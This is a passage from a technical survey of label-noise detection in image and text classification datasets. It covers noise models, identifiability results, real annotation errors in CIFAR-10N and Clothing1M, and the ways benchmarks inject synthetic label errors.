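| Uniform, 40% | 0.60 | 0.044 | 2.6 | 0.97 |
| Pair-flip, 40% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.61 |

With a perfect model, every correct label would have a self-confidence of 0.8 and every wrong label a lower value, so even a small gap would give a perfect ranking. The proof for confident learning by Northcutt and colleagues covers this case. They add that, with exact probabilities, the simpler rule of flagging every label that differs from the model's top class also finds every error, provided that each diagonal entry of the transition matrix is the largest in its row and column.

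Real models make errors, and a larger gap $g$ lets a detector tolerate larger ones. The last column of the table illustrates this by adding an independent, normally distributed error to each example's loss. The errors have a standard deviation of 1, an invented value. The AUROC is then $\Phi(g/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At a 40% noise rate, uniform noise barely affects the ranking, while pair-flip noise brings it close to chance.

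By this measure, 20% pair-flip noise is harder than 40% uniform noise, with a gap as small as that of uniform noise at 69%. Two tests with the same noise rate can therefore differ greatly in difficulty. The calculation assumes that the model's mistakes are equally large under both kinds of noise, which may not be true when a network trains on noisy labels.

### Breaking points

The true class remains the most common label as long as its probability exceeds that of each wrong class. Under uniform noise this requires $1-\eta>\eta/(c-1)$, or

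$$\eta<\frac{c-1}{c},$$

which is 90% for ten classes. Under pair-flip noise it requires $1-\eta>\eta$, so the limit is 50% however many classes there are. Between these extremes, if a class's errors fall equally on $m$ other classes, the limit is $m/(m+1)$. A class that annotators confuse with two others thus breaks at 67%. Beyond the limit the model's top class is a wrong one, and a detector that trusts it flags correct labels and passes errors.

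Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, prove the general rule for data in which every example has one true class. The best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the true ones exactly when, at every point in the data, each diagonal entry of the transition matrix is the largest in its row. In their simulations with uniform flips, a small network's accuracy on handwritten digits stayed nearly constant until about 90% noise, then fell sharply. *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025) derives the same two limits, $(c-1)/c$ and 1/2, for training with certain noise-tolerant loss functions.

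These limits assume unlimited data. With few examples, pair-flip noise causes errors well before it reaches 50%. Suppose SimiFeat takes a vote among eleven labels, all from examples with the same true class, and each label has a 40% chance of being wrong. Under pair-flip noise, the wrong labels are all the same, so the vote picks the wrong class whenever at least six are wrong, which happens about 25% of the time. Under uniform noise with ten classes, the wrong labels are spread across nine classes, and the vote fails less than 2% of the time.

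The rule also changes if some examples have no single true class. Suppose a blurred photograph is a cat with probability 0.55 and a dog with probability 0.45. Under 20% uniform noise with three classes, its label is "cat" with probability 0.485 and "dog" with probability 0.415, so "cat" remains the most likely label. Under pair-flip noise at the same rate, which turns cats into dogs and dogs into fish, the probabilities are 0.44 for "cat" and 0.47 for "dog", so the most likely label changes even though the noise rate is far below 50%. Zhu and colleagues prove that uniform noise, below its limit, is the only kind that preserves the top class for every possible mixture of classes. The noise rate may vary between examples, but each example's errors must be spread equally across all the wrong classes.

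### When most labels in a region are wrong

The average noise rate can be acceptable even when most labels in some regions are wrong. For example, annotators might label 200 of 1,000 husky photographs "wolf", mislabelling 40 of the 800 clear photographs (5%) and 160 of the 200 taken in snow (80%). The husky row of the transition matrix would then give "husky" 0.8 and "wolf" 0.2, the same as under 20% pair-flip noise.

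If the errors were spread evenly over the 1,000 photographs, a detector with exact probabilities would find all of them. Here, 160 of the 200 errors are in the snow photographs, and a detector that takes a vote among similar photographs works only on the clear ones, where it flags the other 40 errors. In the snow, "wolf" wins the vote, so the detector flags the 40 correct "husky" labels and misses the 160 wrong "wolf" labels. Overall, its precision is 50% and its recall is 20%. Cross-validation does not help, because the same confusion recurs in every fold.

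The ranking suffers less than the vote. Sorted by self-confidence, the photographs fall into four groups:

| Photographs | Recorded label | Self-confidence | Number | Label is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | wolf | 0.05 | 40 | wrong |
| Snow | husky | 0.20 | 40 | right |
| Snow | wolf | 0.80 | 160 | wrong |
| Clear | husky | 0.95 | 760 | right |

With a budget of 200, the detector flags 160 of the 200 errors, and the AUROC is 0.96. The wrong labels on the snow photographs still look slightly more suspect than correct labels elsewhere because annotators disagreed more about those photographs. This advantage would disappear at an error rate of 95% in the snow, where the wrong labels would have the same self-confidence as the correct labels on clear photographs. Correctly labelled photographs in an ambiguous region would also have middling self-confidence, so they would be ranked among the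 errors. George and colleagues point out that if many similar examples are split equally between two classes, none of the labels should count as an error. If the examples are few and mixed, they expect detectors to fail without further assumptions.

Zhu and colleagues use *relative signal strength*, which compares the true class's lead over the other classes in the noisy labels with its lead in the clean ones. For an example with one true class, the clean lead is 1, so the strength equals the noisy lead. At 40% noise, it is 0.56 under uniform noise with ten classes and 0.20 under pair-flip noise. It is zero for the huskies in the snow because their most likely noisy label is wrong.

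They prove a limit for any classifier that learns from noisy labels alone. If the signal may be absent in a share $\varepsilon$ of the data, no method can guarantee an error rate closer than $\frac{c-1}{c}\varepsilon$ to the best achievable, where $c$ is the number of classes. With two classes and no signal in 20% of the data, that gap is 10 percentage points, and more data of the same kind would not reduce it. Where the signal is present, the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/(\kappa\sqrt n)$, where $\kappa$ is the signal strength and $n$ is the number of examples. If $\kappa$ falls from 0.56 to 0.20, reaching the same bound therefore takes nearly eight times as many examples.

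The theorem does not show how common such regions are. CIFAR-10N is a set of human labels for CIFAR-10, and in its noisiest version 40% of the labels are wrong. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the most likely noisy label in that version is wrong for at most 4% of the examples. They got this estimate by comparing two simple classifiers, one trained on the clean labels and one on the noisy labels. Such classifiers smooth over small pockets of error, so the true share could be higher. Real errors cluster on particular kinds of example, as the next section describes.

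But structured noise is not always harder. Diochnos shows that, with two classes and a true rule the learner can represent, label noise chosen by an adversary requires no more data than random noise. In the usual version of that model, the adversary controls the labels of a random share of the examples. If that share is below one half, correct labels remain the majority everywhere, so the adversary cannot create a region like the snow.

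### When noisy labels determine the clean ones

A detector in the husky example could recover all the errors if it were given the rate at which annotators mislabel huskies in snow (80%). Learning this rate from the labels themselves requires the noise to be *identifiable*, which means that only one combination of true classes and error rates fits the observed labels, however many examples there are.

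With one label per example and no further assumptions, it is not. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2022), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, give a case with two classes. Among examples with the same features, 70% of the labels are positive. At least two explanations fit:

| | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 100% | 70% |
| Positives recorded as negative | 30% | 10% |
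| Negatives recorded as positive | 30% | 23.3% |
| Recorded as positive | 70% | 70% |
| Negative labels that are wrong | all | 23% |
| Positive labels that are wrong | none | 10% |

The last two rows follow from the others. Under the first explanation, a detector should flag every negative label, but under the second, most of those labels are correct. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023), in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, construct a similar pair of explanations for three classes. The problem affects class-dependent as well as instance-dependent noise. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) finds that class-dependent error rates are not identifiable without further assumptions about the data.

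**Several annotators.** Repeated labels can resolve the ambiguity. With two classes there are three unknowns: the share of examples that are truly positive and the two error rates. If $n$ annotators label each example independently, the counts of positive labels give $n$ independent frequencies, so at least three annotators are needed. Liu, Cheng and Zhang prove that three labels per example are necessary and sufficient for any number of classes if the transition matrix has full rank, meaning that no class's row is a linear combination of the others. Nguyen and colleagues drop the full-rank condition and need $2c-1$ labels per example for $c$ classes, which is 19 for ten classes and 1,999 for the 1,000 classes of WebVision, a collection of web images.

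These results concern error rates and do not guarantee that a majority vote is right. If each of three annotators independently has an 80% chance of calling a husky in snow a wolf, their majority is wrong about 90% of the time. The theorems also do not determine which class is which. Repeated labels can reveal two groups with different label patterns, but deciding which group is "husky" requires a further assumption, usually that the correct label is the most common.

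**Clusterability.** SimiFeat assumes that close neighbours share a true class and a transition matrix, so the labels of an example and its two nearest neighbours can be treated as three annotators' labels for one example. Liu, Cheng and Zhang cite earlier measurements in which around 80% or more of examples shared a class with both neighbours, even when the features came from training on noisy labels. They also found that better features improve the estimate of the matrix. With 30% asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10, the average error per entry fell from 0.145 with features trained on the noisy labels to 0.037 with the best self-supervised features, which are learned without labels.

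An **anchor point** is an example that certainly belongs to one class. The probabilities of its noisy labels are that class's row of the transition matrix, so a model that predicts noisy labels well can give the whole matrix from one anchor point per class. *Dual T* (2020) describes this as a widely used way to estimate the matrix. The method assumes that the noise is the same for all members of a class. In the husky example, the obvious anchor points are the clear photographs, which give an estimated error rate of 5%, but the true rate is 20% overall and 80% in the snow.

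Recent work only partly relaxes the assumptions of the anchor-point method. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) still assumes a single matrix for the whole dataset. *MIND* (2026) allows a mixture of several matrices but requires each to have a region of the feature space where it alone applies. Both also require the diagonal entries to dominate, which excludes cases like the huskies in the snow.

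**Bounded noise.** Another approach is to assume a limit on the noise at every point. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires the two error rates of a two-class problem to add up to less than 1 everywhere, so that a label always carries some information. The snow example can meet this condition. If annotators call 80% of huskies "wolf" and 5% of wolves "husky", the sum is 0.85 and a "husky" label is still evidence of a husky, even though most huskies have the wrong label. *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (2025) uses the stricter condition that every example has less than a 50% chance of a wrong label, which excludes such regions. Neither limit specifies the exact error rates, but with two classes and one true class per example, the stricter one guarantees that each example's most likely label is right.

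**A small clean set.** If the matrix is known, the true class probabilities follow from the noisy ones, as *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) explains. With two classes, let $q$ be the share of positive labels, $e_+$ the error rate for true positives and $e_-$ the error rate for true negatives. The share of true positives is

$$p=\frac{q-e_-}{1-e_+-e_-}.$$

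For the two explanations in the table, this gives 1 and 0.7. Experts can estimate the error rates by checking a sample of labels, but a small sample may reveal only the average. Among 50 huskies chosen at random, they would find about ten errors, eight of them in the snow. If they recorded only the total, they would apply a rate of 20% to every husky. They would need to look at which photographs were mislabeled to discover that most of the errors were in the snow.

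Even if we know the noise process exactly, we may not be able to tell which labels are wrong. *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* stresses that this knowledge gives only a probability of error for each label. Under the second explanation above, 23% of the negative labels are wrong, but no detector can tell which ones because the examples have identical features.

### When the order of detectors should change

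A smaller gap makes detection harder for every method that relies on the model's predictions, but it does not by itself change which method is best. With exact probabilities and one true class per example, loss and margin both rank all the errors first under uniform noise and under pair-flip noise below 50%. Which of the two is better can change only if the noise affects one signal more than the other.

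This can happen when a dataset contains hard but correctly labelled examples. The table lists five hypothetical photographs from a ten-class dataset. A higher score means a more suspect label. In the first and last rows, each class not shown has a probability of 0.089.

| Photograph | Recorded label | Strongest other class | Loss | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, correct, no clear rival | 0.20 | 0.089 | 1.61 | −0.81 |
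| Clear, pair-flipped | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.61 | 1.39 |
| Clear, uniformly flipped | 0.022 | 0.80 | 3.81 | 3.58 |
| Correct, looks like another class | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 0.85 |
| Hard, uniformly flipped | 0.089 | 0.20 | 2.42 | 0.81 |

The first two photographs have the same loss, but their margins have opposite signs because only the second has another class that is more likely than the recorded label. The photograph in the third row, a clear one with a uniformly flipped label, stands out on both scores. Testing with uniform flips can therefore fail to reveal a weakness of the loss that appears under pair-flip noise. The margin also does better in experiments on real errors, covered later.

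The last two photographs show the opposite case. The fourth is correctly labeled but resembles another class, as a husky may resemble a wolf, and its margin is slightly higher than that of the fifth, which is a real error. The loss ranks these two correctly. Which score works better depends on how many correctly labeled examples are vague and how many resemble one particular class, which the noise model alone does not determine.

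When label errors are concentrated in one region, a detector's performance should depend on where it gets its information. Switching between neighbour voting and cross-validated loss would help little, since both use the recorded labels, which are wrong for the huskies in the snow. A vision-language model that has never seen those labels should improve relative to both methods when errors are local, unless its own training data contained the same confusion.

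## Observation: what real labelling errors look like

Pickler and colleagues test detectors on CIFAR-10N, Clothing1M and Food-101N, three image collections with real labelling errors and a second, more reliable judgement of at least some labels. Paid workers made the errors in CIFAR-10N, while those in the other two come from automatic collection on the web.

### Datasets with a second label

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) created CIFAR-10N for *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* by paying workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to relabel the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10. A worker received ten photographs at a time, each only 32 pixels square, and had two minutes to assign each one to one of the ten classes. The base payment was $0.03 per batch, with a bonus for workers who did more than the average amount of work. Three different workers labelled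 each photograph, and 747 people took part. Wei and colleagues blocked workers whose answers followed a fixed pattern, but they did not use the original CIFAR-10 labels, which serve as the true labels, to accept or reject anyone's work.

The three answers per photograph yield five sets of labels:

| Label set | Label used | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random 1, 2 and 3 | The first, second or third answer | 17.23%, 18.12%, 17.64% |
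| Aggregate | The majority answer, or a random one if all three differ | 9.03% |
| Worst | A wrong answer if there is one, otherwise the correct label | 40.21% |

Pickler and colleagues report a label error rate of 9.01% for the aggregate set. No ordinary labelling project would produce the worst set, because building it requires knowing which answers are wrong. A photograph is mislabeled in the worst set if any of its three workers got it wrong, but in the aggregate set only if at least two did.

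CIFAR-100N gives each CIFAR-100 photograph a label from one worker. In a pilot, workers took five to six minutes per photograph to choose among the 100 classes. Wei and colleagues therefore had workers first choose one of 20 groups, such as "fish" or "trees", and then a class within it. The workers chose the wrong class for 40.20% of the photographs and the wrong group for 25.60%.

Clothing1M contains about a million photographs from online shops, in 14 classes of clothing. *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (2024) says that the labels come from the text around each photograph. The collectors kept a photograph only if exactly one of the 14 class keywords appeared in that text, and used that keyword as the label. People later labelled about 72,000 of the photographs by hand, which gave an estimated noise rate of 38.5%. Pickler and colleagues use the training photographs that have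 both a keyword label and a hand label, and 38.26% of these keyword labels are wrong. The error rate varies greatly between classes. In the fourth class, 149 labels are correct and 1,185 are wrong, a noise rate of 89%.

In *CleanNet*, Lee, He and colleagues (2017) collected the 310,000 photographs of Food-101N from Google, Bing, Yelp and TripAdvisor, using the names of 101 dishes. They estimated that 80% of the labels were correct. They also flagged whether each of about 60,000 photographs matches its label. Pickler and colleagues calculate a noise rate of 18.51% from these flags.

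The flags do not record what a mislabeled photograph shows. A wrong "ramen" label could be on a photograph of pho, which would be confusion between similar classes, or on one of a restaurant's front door, which belongs to none of the 101 classes. Without the true classes, one cannot compute a transition matrix for Food-101N or tell whether its errors are closer to uniform or pair-flip noise. Pickler and colleagues could plot only the noise rate of each recorded class, and they could not explain why a different kind of score did best on this dataset.

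### Confusion between similar classes

The transition matrices of CIFAR-10N have a few large off-diagonal entries, and the rest are low and roughly equal. Workers mistook trucks and automobiles for each other about 25–30% of the time, far more often than they confused most other pairs, and they usually mistook animals for other animals. The confusion was asymmetric, with workers preferring "automobile" to "truck" and "horse" to "deer". Wei and colleagues describe this pattern as a mixture of uniform and asymmetric noise.

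In CIFAR-100N, the wrong labels in most classes come mainly from three or fewer other classes. About 20% of the snakes and worms have each other's label, and workers also confused boys with babies, girls and men. Each class has 500 photographs, but workers used the label "man" more than 750 times and "streetcar" only about 200 times. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common label was a wrong one, which puts these classes past the breaking point described in the previous section.

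In CIFAR-100N, 40.2% of the labels are wrong, and nearly two thirds of these (25.6 percentage points) are in a different group from the true class. Even these errors are not random. For example, workers often confused whales, in the group "aquatic mammals", with sharks, in "fish", because they look alike in a tiny photograph.

### Errors that depend on the example

A transition matrix with a few large entries is still compatible with asymmetric noise, in which all members of a class run the same risk. Wei and colleagues tested this assumption on CIFAR-10N in four steps:

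1. They took image features from a network trained on the correct labels and divided the photographs of each class into five clusters of similar images.
2. For each cluster, they counted how often workers chose each label. This gives a separate row of the transition matrix for, say, each of five kinds of deer photograph.
3. They generated synthetic labels with the same overall transition matrix but no dependence on the image, and computed the same rows.
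4. They measured the distance between the human and synthetic rows, and compared it with the distance between synthetic rows from two different clusterings, which differ only by chance.

They repeated the procedure ten times with randomly altered images. The human rows were much further from the synthetic ones than chance would explain, with a p-value of $1.8\times10^{-36}$. That figure overstates the evidence, because the ten repetitions reuse the same human labels and are not independent. But the result also held separately for nine of the ten classes, all but automobiles.

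The evidence from CIFAR-100N is weaker. The test rejected class-dependent noise for the dataset as a whole, but for only about 50 of the 100 classes individually. Wei and colleagues conclude that human errors may depend only on the class in some cases. Another possible explanation for the result is that the test is less sensitive on this dataset, where a cluster contains about 100 photographs instead of 1,000.

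The accuracy of classifiers gives some idea of how much the dependence matters, which a p-value does not show. A standard network reached 77.7% accuracy when trained on the worst label set of CIFAR-10N, compared with 86.7% when trained on synthetic labels with the same transition matrix. The noise rate and the class confusions were the same, so the nine-point gap must come from which photographs were mislabeled. On CIFAR-100N the gap was only 1.2 points.

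Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, tested Clothing1M in a different way. Suppose that the errors depend only on the true class. Then even a classifier that recognised every garment could do no better at predicting the recorded label than to name the most common label for that type of garment. Chen and colleagues estimated the transition matrix and class sizes from the hand-labelled photographs and calculated that this strategy would be wrong 38.17% of the time:

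$$1-\sum_i w_i\max_j T_{ij}=0.3817,$$

where $w_i$ is the share of photographs in class $i$. No classifier should do better on photographs outside its training data, apart from luck.

A network trained on 500,000 randomly chosen photographs predicted the recorded labels of the rest with an error rate of only 16.05%. If labelling errors depended only on the class, the probability of an error rate this low would be below $10^{-21250}$. This calculation treats the estimated noise matrix and class sizes as exact, but estimation error would have to amount to 22 percentage points to explain the result.

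The network had learned to predict many of the labelling errors. It agreed with the recorded label on 84% of the unseen photographs, although only about 62% of those labels were correct. Even if it agreed with every correct label, it must have reproduced the wrong label on at least 22% of the photographs, which is 58% of all the errors. A cross-validated detector that flags only disagreements between the recorded label and this network's prediction would miss all of these errors. This is the same problem as with the huskies in the snow, on a much larger scale. The network could probably learn the errors because similar garments are sold with similar descriptions, so the keyword rule repeats the same mistakes.

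### Hard photographs and careless workers

CIFAR-10N has three answers per photograph, so we can check whether workers mislabel the same photographs. The table compares the rates Wei and colleagues report with those expected if the three workers made mistakes independently and every wrong class were equally likely. Batches 3 and 5 are two of the ten batches into which Wei and colleagues divided the photographs.

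| Photographs | Single answers wrong | At least one of three wrong: reported (expected) | Wrong after majority vote: reported (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 17.7% | 40.2% (44.2%) | 9.0% (6.0%) |
| Batch 5 | 13.3% | 30.4% (34.9%) | 7.1% (3.5%) |
| Batch 3 | 25.1% | 59.4% (58.0%) | 10.8% (11.5%) |

Across the whole dataset, fewer photographs have any wrong answer than independent mistakes would produce, but more are still wrong after the vote. Both differences suggest that errors are concentrated on the same photographs. Confusion between two similar classes explains only part of this, because even if all wrong answers for a class were identical, independent mistakes would leave only 8.3% of the labels wrong after the vote. The remaining difference could come from hard photographs or from classes that are harder than others.

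Batch 3 is an exception. Wei and colleagues assigned photographs to batches at random, so batch 3 should be no harder to label than batch 5. But the workers on batch 3 made nearly twice as many errors, and a majority vote removed most of the extra errors, as it would if they were random. Wei and colleagues suspect that more workers on batch 3 deliberately submitted poor answers.

Some real noise is close to uniform, because clerical slips, such as clicking the wrong button, have little to do with what a photograph shows. In their pilot, Wei and colleagues also encountered bots that could submit random answers, so they redesigned the task to keep bots out. Very fast clicking was rare in the final data, with at most 0.2% of assignments taking less than ten seconds.

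Working conditions also affect the noise rate. CIFAR-10H, an earlier collection of human labels for the 10,000 test photographs of CIFAR-10, set no time limit and excluded participants who scored below 75% on easy photographs. About 5% of its individual labels are wrong, compared with about 18% in CIFAR-10N. The photographs are different but come from the same ten classes, so many of the errors in CIFAR-10N probably come from haste or inattention. Such errors need not be uniform, since a hurried worker may still be more likely to mistake a truck for a car than for a frog.

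Voting works less well when workers don't know enough to answer correctly. Wei and colleagues found that combining three answers reduced the noise less on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. Few people can tell an oak from a maple in a tiny photograph, so asking two more people helps little.

### Annotators' habits in a text dataset

Individual annotators also differ. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, studied these differences in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, whether "a musician is performing for an audience" follows from "a man is playing a guitar on a stage" depends on how much the reader takes for granted. Four annotators each labelled the same 500 pairs of sentences and explained their choices. Two months later, they judged the collected labels and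 explanations without knowing whose they were.

Chew and colleagues counted a label as an error if it differed from the consensus. They used a regression model to separate the effects of the sentence pair, the annotator and the labelling session. The standard deviations on the log-odds scale were 0.74 for pairs, 0.30 for annotators and 0.22 for sessions. A pair one standard deviation harder than average has about 2.1 times the odds of an error, and an annotator one standard deviation more error-prone than average has 1.35 times the odds. The session effect means that the same person's accuracy differed between the two sessions.

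Ambiguity had the largest effect. The odds of an error were nine times as high for ambiguous pairs, which in a typical case raises the error rate from about 6% to 35%. However, Chew and colleagues identified the ambiguous pairs from the annotations themselves, so part of this effect follows from how they defined ambiguity. Sentence length and word overlap between the two sentences had no clear effect.

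When a label counted as an error only if the annotator who had chosen it later rejected it, the differences between sentence pairs almost disappeared (0.05), while those between annotators grew to 1.19. Annotators were also less likely to reject their own labels on ambiguous pairs than on clear ones. On the ambiguous pairs, they disagreed with the consensus but stood by their reading. With only four annotators, the size of the differences between them is uncertain.

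A single transition matrix per class cannot represent such habits, because the probability of an error also depends on who labelled the example. These habits affect a dataset more if a few people do most of the labelling. In CIFAR-10N, workers labelled 201 photographs on average, with a standard deviation of 329, so some labelled many more.

### When the answer key is a judgement

George and colleagues count a label as wrong when its probability falls below a threshold. If an example plausibly belongs to two classes, the choice of threshold can determine which detector looks better.

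An invented set of 1,000 photographs of cats and dogs contains 900 clear ones, 50 of which have the wrong label. The other 100 are so blurred that careful observers would say "cat" 60% of the time and "dog" 40%, and 40 of these are labelled "dog". Detector A flags the 50 clear errors and the 40 blurred photographs labelled "dog". Detector B flags only the 50 clear errors.

| Threshold | Errors in the answer key | Detector A: precision, recall | Detector B: precision, recall |
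|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 56% |
| 0.3 | 50 | 56%, 100% | 100%, 100% |

Detector A is perfect under the first threshold and detector B under the second, although neither the photographs nor the labels have changed.

Without such probabilities, the creators of real datasets have to settle each case in some other way. CIFAR-100 gives every photograph a single class, but some photographs show more than one. In several, a man is holding a flatfish. The official label is "flatfish", so "man" counts as an error in the answer key even though it correctly describes part of the picture. A detector that does not flag "man" then appears to have missed an error.

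The official label can also be wrong. In CIFAR-10N, all three workers agreed with each other on 60.27% of the photographs, but all three matched the official label on only 59.79%. On the other 0.5% or so, roughly 240 photographs, they independently chose the same class, and it differed from the official label. Some of these are probably shared mistakes about blurry images, and others may be errors in CIFAR-10 itself. They make up about 5% of the errors in the aggregate set, which is enough to affect a comparison between detectors that are only a point or two apart.

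## How benchmarks create label errors, and why most use uniform flips

Most tests of detectors use injected errors, because the experimenter already has a record of which labels were changed and can score the detector against it. Goswami and colleagues describe this as far more common and scalable than having experts check what a detector flags.

### Why uniform flips prevail

Uniform flips are the easiest label errors to create. They don't require a trained model, records of individual annotators or knowledge of which classes look alike, so they work on any dataset with fairly clean labels. AQuA's sample code adds uniform noise to CIFAR-10 with one command, and its only setting is a noise rate of 0.2.

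A single number also describes the noise completely, which makes an experiment easy to report and repeat. Pickler and colleagues chose uniform and pair-flip noise partly for this reason. The choice is also conventional, because researchers have to test a new method the same way as earlier ones. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, compare methods of training on noisy labels and include uniform noise because it is controlled, widely used and allows fair comparison. According to *Noisy Label Processing for Classification*, noise that does not depend on the features remains the baseline because it is simple to generate, even though it cannot model realistic errors.

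The benchmark by Pickler and colleagues has 13 settings with injected noise, of which 11 use uniform flips and two use pair-flips. All seven tabular datasets have only uniform noise, at 20%. The choice between uniform and pair-flip noise makes no difference for card fraud and mushrooms, which have only two classes. But the letter recognition dataset has 26 classes, so its log-odds gap is 3.2 larger under uniform than under pair-flip noise. The benchmark's four settings with real errors all use photographs, so its tabular results cover only uniform noise, the easiest kind.

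The papers that introduced the main detectors used a wider range of tests. Northcutt and colleagues designed confident learning for asymmetric noise. According to Goswami and colleagues, AUM and SimiFeat were both tested on Clothing100K, a subset of Clothing1M with real errors, and SimiFeat was also tested on CIFAR-10N. They criticize the AUM and confident learning papers for the amount of noise, since some experiments in this literature corrupt more than half of the labels and sometimes 80%. They counted more than 40 datasets and 47 classifier architectures in earlier studies but give no such count for types of noise, so the evidence that uniform flips dominate consists of examples and descriptions in surveys.

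An answer key that lists only the labels the experimenter flipped counts errors already in the dataset as correct labels. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 labels are already wrong and the experimenter flips another 20. A perfect detector flags all 50, but the answer key lists only 20, so the detector's measured precision is 40%. The distortion is largest at low noise rates, which are also the most realistic for carefully labelled data.

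### Two versions of a uniform flip

Some generators draw the new label from all $c$ classes, while others exclude the correct one. In the first version, a nominal rate $r$ produces a realised rate of

$$r\,\frac{c-1}{c}.$$

The shortfall is largest with two classes, where reassigning 30% of the labels at random makes only 15% of all labels wrong. Of two studies that use "30% uniform noise" on the same two-class dataset, one can therefore have twice as many label errors as the other.

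At very high noise rates, whether the uniform draw includes the true class can determine whether the task is solvable at all. Ma and colleagues describe uniform noise as a draw from all classes including the true one, but their formula, $\eta/(k-1)$ for each class, is for a draw that excludes it. One of their datasets, PathMNIST, has nine classes of tissue image, and they test it at a nominal noise rate of 90%. If the draw includes the true class, 20% of the labels are still correct and each wrong class gets 10%, so the true class remains the most common. If the draw excludes it, only 10% are correct and each wrong class gets 11.25%. A standard network reached 93.8% accuracy at a nominal 50% but only 13.4% at a nominal 90%, close to the 11% expected from guessing, which suggests that the experiments followed the formula.

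The number of errors also varies by chance. If a program flips each of 1,000 labels independently with a probability of 2%, it usually creates between 11 and 29 errors. Choosing exactly 20 labels to flip avoids this variation.

### Pair-flips and flips between similar classes

The usual pair-flip generator, which AQuA also uses, moves labels to the next class in the dataset's numbering. Like human errors, pair-flips put labels in only a few wrong classes, but the numbering determines which ones. CIFAR-10 lists its classes alphabetically, so the generator relabels cars as birds, dogs as frogs and trucks as airplanes, whereas the workers who labelled CIFAR-10N mainly confused trucks with cars.

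The rule makes more sense when the classes have a natural order. Doctors grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in five steps from normal to proliferative, and a grade that is off by one is a plausible mistake. But the rule also flips some labels from the last class to the first, which marks some of the most severe cases as "normal".

To get more plausible pairs, an experimenter can choose them by hand. The usual version on CIFAR-10 turns trucks into automobiles and deer into horses, which are also the directions that the CIFAR-10N workers favoured. For a dataset with hundreds of classes or unfamiliar ones, hand-picking is impractical, and a trained model can supply the confusions:

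1. Train a classifier on the clean labels.
2. Count how often it predicts class $j$ for examples of class $i$.
3. Divide each row of counts by its total and use the result as the transition matrix.

AQuA calls this class-dependent noise. The matrix reflects which classes resemble each other, at least to the classifier, but its noise rate equals the classifier's error rate. A classifier that gets 97% of its training examples right produces 3% noise, so the experimenter has to rescale the off-diagonal entries to reach any other rate. AQuA apparently omits this step. In one set of its experiments, the class-dependent scores at nominal rates of 10% and 40% are identical to the last digit for all four detectors on all 16 datasets.

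### Random projections

The generators above treat all members of a class alike. The most common way to make errors depend on the example comes from Xia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Part-dependent Label Noise*. It takes a clean dataset and a nominal noise rate $\tau$, and works as follows:

1. For each example $i$, draw a flip rate $q_i$ from a normal distribution with mean $\tau$ and standard deviation 0.1, truncated to the range from 0 to 1.
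2. For each true class $y$, fill a table $W_y$ with random numbers from a standard normal distribution. It has one row per feature and one column per class.
3. Multiply the features of each example by the table for its class, which gives one score per class: $s=x_iW_{y_i}$.
4. Remove the true class, turn the other scores into probabilities with softmax, and multiply them by $q_i$.
5. Draw the recorded label, with a probability of $1-q_i$ for the true class and the probabilities from step 4 for the others.

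For example, a photograph of a cat might have a flip rate of 0.2 and scores of −1 for "dog" and 1 for "fish". Softmax converts the scores to 0.12 and 0.88, so the photograph keeps its label with probability 0.80 and is relabeled "dog" with probability 0.02 or "fish" with probability 0.18.

Step 1 does not use the features, so they affect only which wrong label an example gets. A blurred photograph is no more likely to be mislabeled than a sharp one. Papers classify the result as instance-dependent noise, although the examples to mislabel are chosen completely at random. The procedure therefore does not reproduce people's tendency to make more mistakes on hard examples, which is the main reason for studying such noise.

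The choice of wrong class is not realistic either. The table contains random numbers, so a cat is as likely to be mislabeled "ship" as "dog". Ma and colleagues likewise note that random directions may not be suitable for simulating experts' mistakes. The generator is realistic in one respect, since it gives nearly identical photographs of the same class nearly identical scores, so they tend to get the same wrong label.

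With many features, each example has in effect only one possible wrong class. If the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 photograph are standardised, the scores have a standard deviation of about 55, and softmax gives almost all the probability to the highest score. For a model that learned this pattern exactly, the log-odds gap would be as small as under pair-flip noise. If the model learned only the average for each class, the noise would amount to a mixture of wrong labels, which is easier to handle.

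Xia and colleagues propose a training method that describes the noise as a combination of matrices for different parts of an image. Their generator does not use parts, although the paper's title can suggest that it does. Others have adopted the generator because it is easy to run and earlier papers used it, much the same reasons that uniform flips are common. *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) and AQuA both follow it. *Transferring Annotator- and Instance-dependent Transition Matrix for Learning from Crowds* (2023) extends it to several simulated annotators and adds an upper limit on the flip rates.

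### What truncation does to the noise rate

Step 1 also changes the amount of noise. A normal distribution with a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points has 42% of its values below zero. Truncation discards them and keeps only the higher values, which raises the average. With $\sigma=0.1$ and an upper limit too far away to matter, the average flip rate is

$$\tau+\sigma\,\frac{\varphi(\tau/\sigma)}{\Phi(\tau/\sigma)},$$

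where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. For a nominal 2%, this is 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.391/0.579, or 8.8%. The last column of the table also takes the upper limit into account, which lowers the average at very high rates.

| Nominal rate | 0% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average flip rate | 8.0% | 8.8% | 10.1% | 12.9% | 20.6% | 40.0% | 87.1% |

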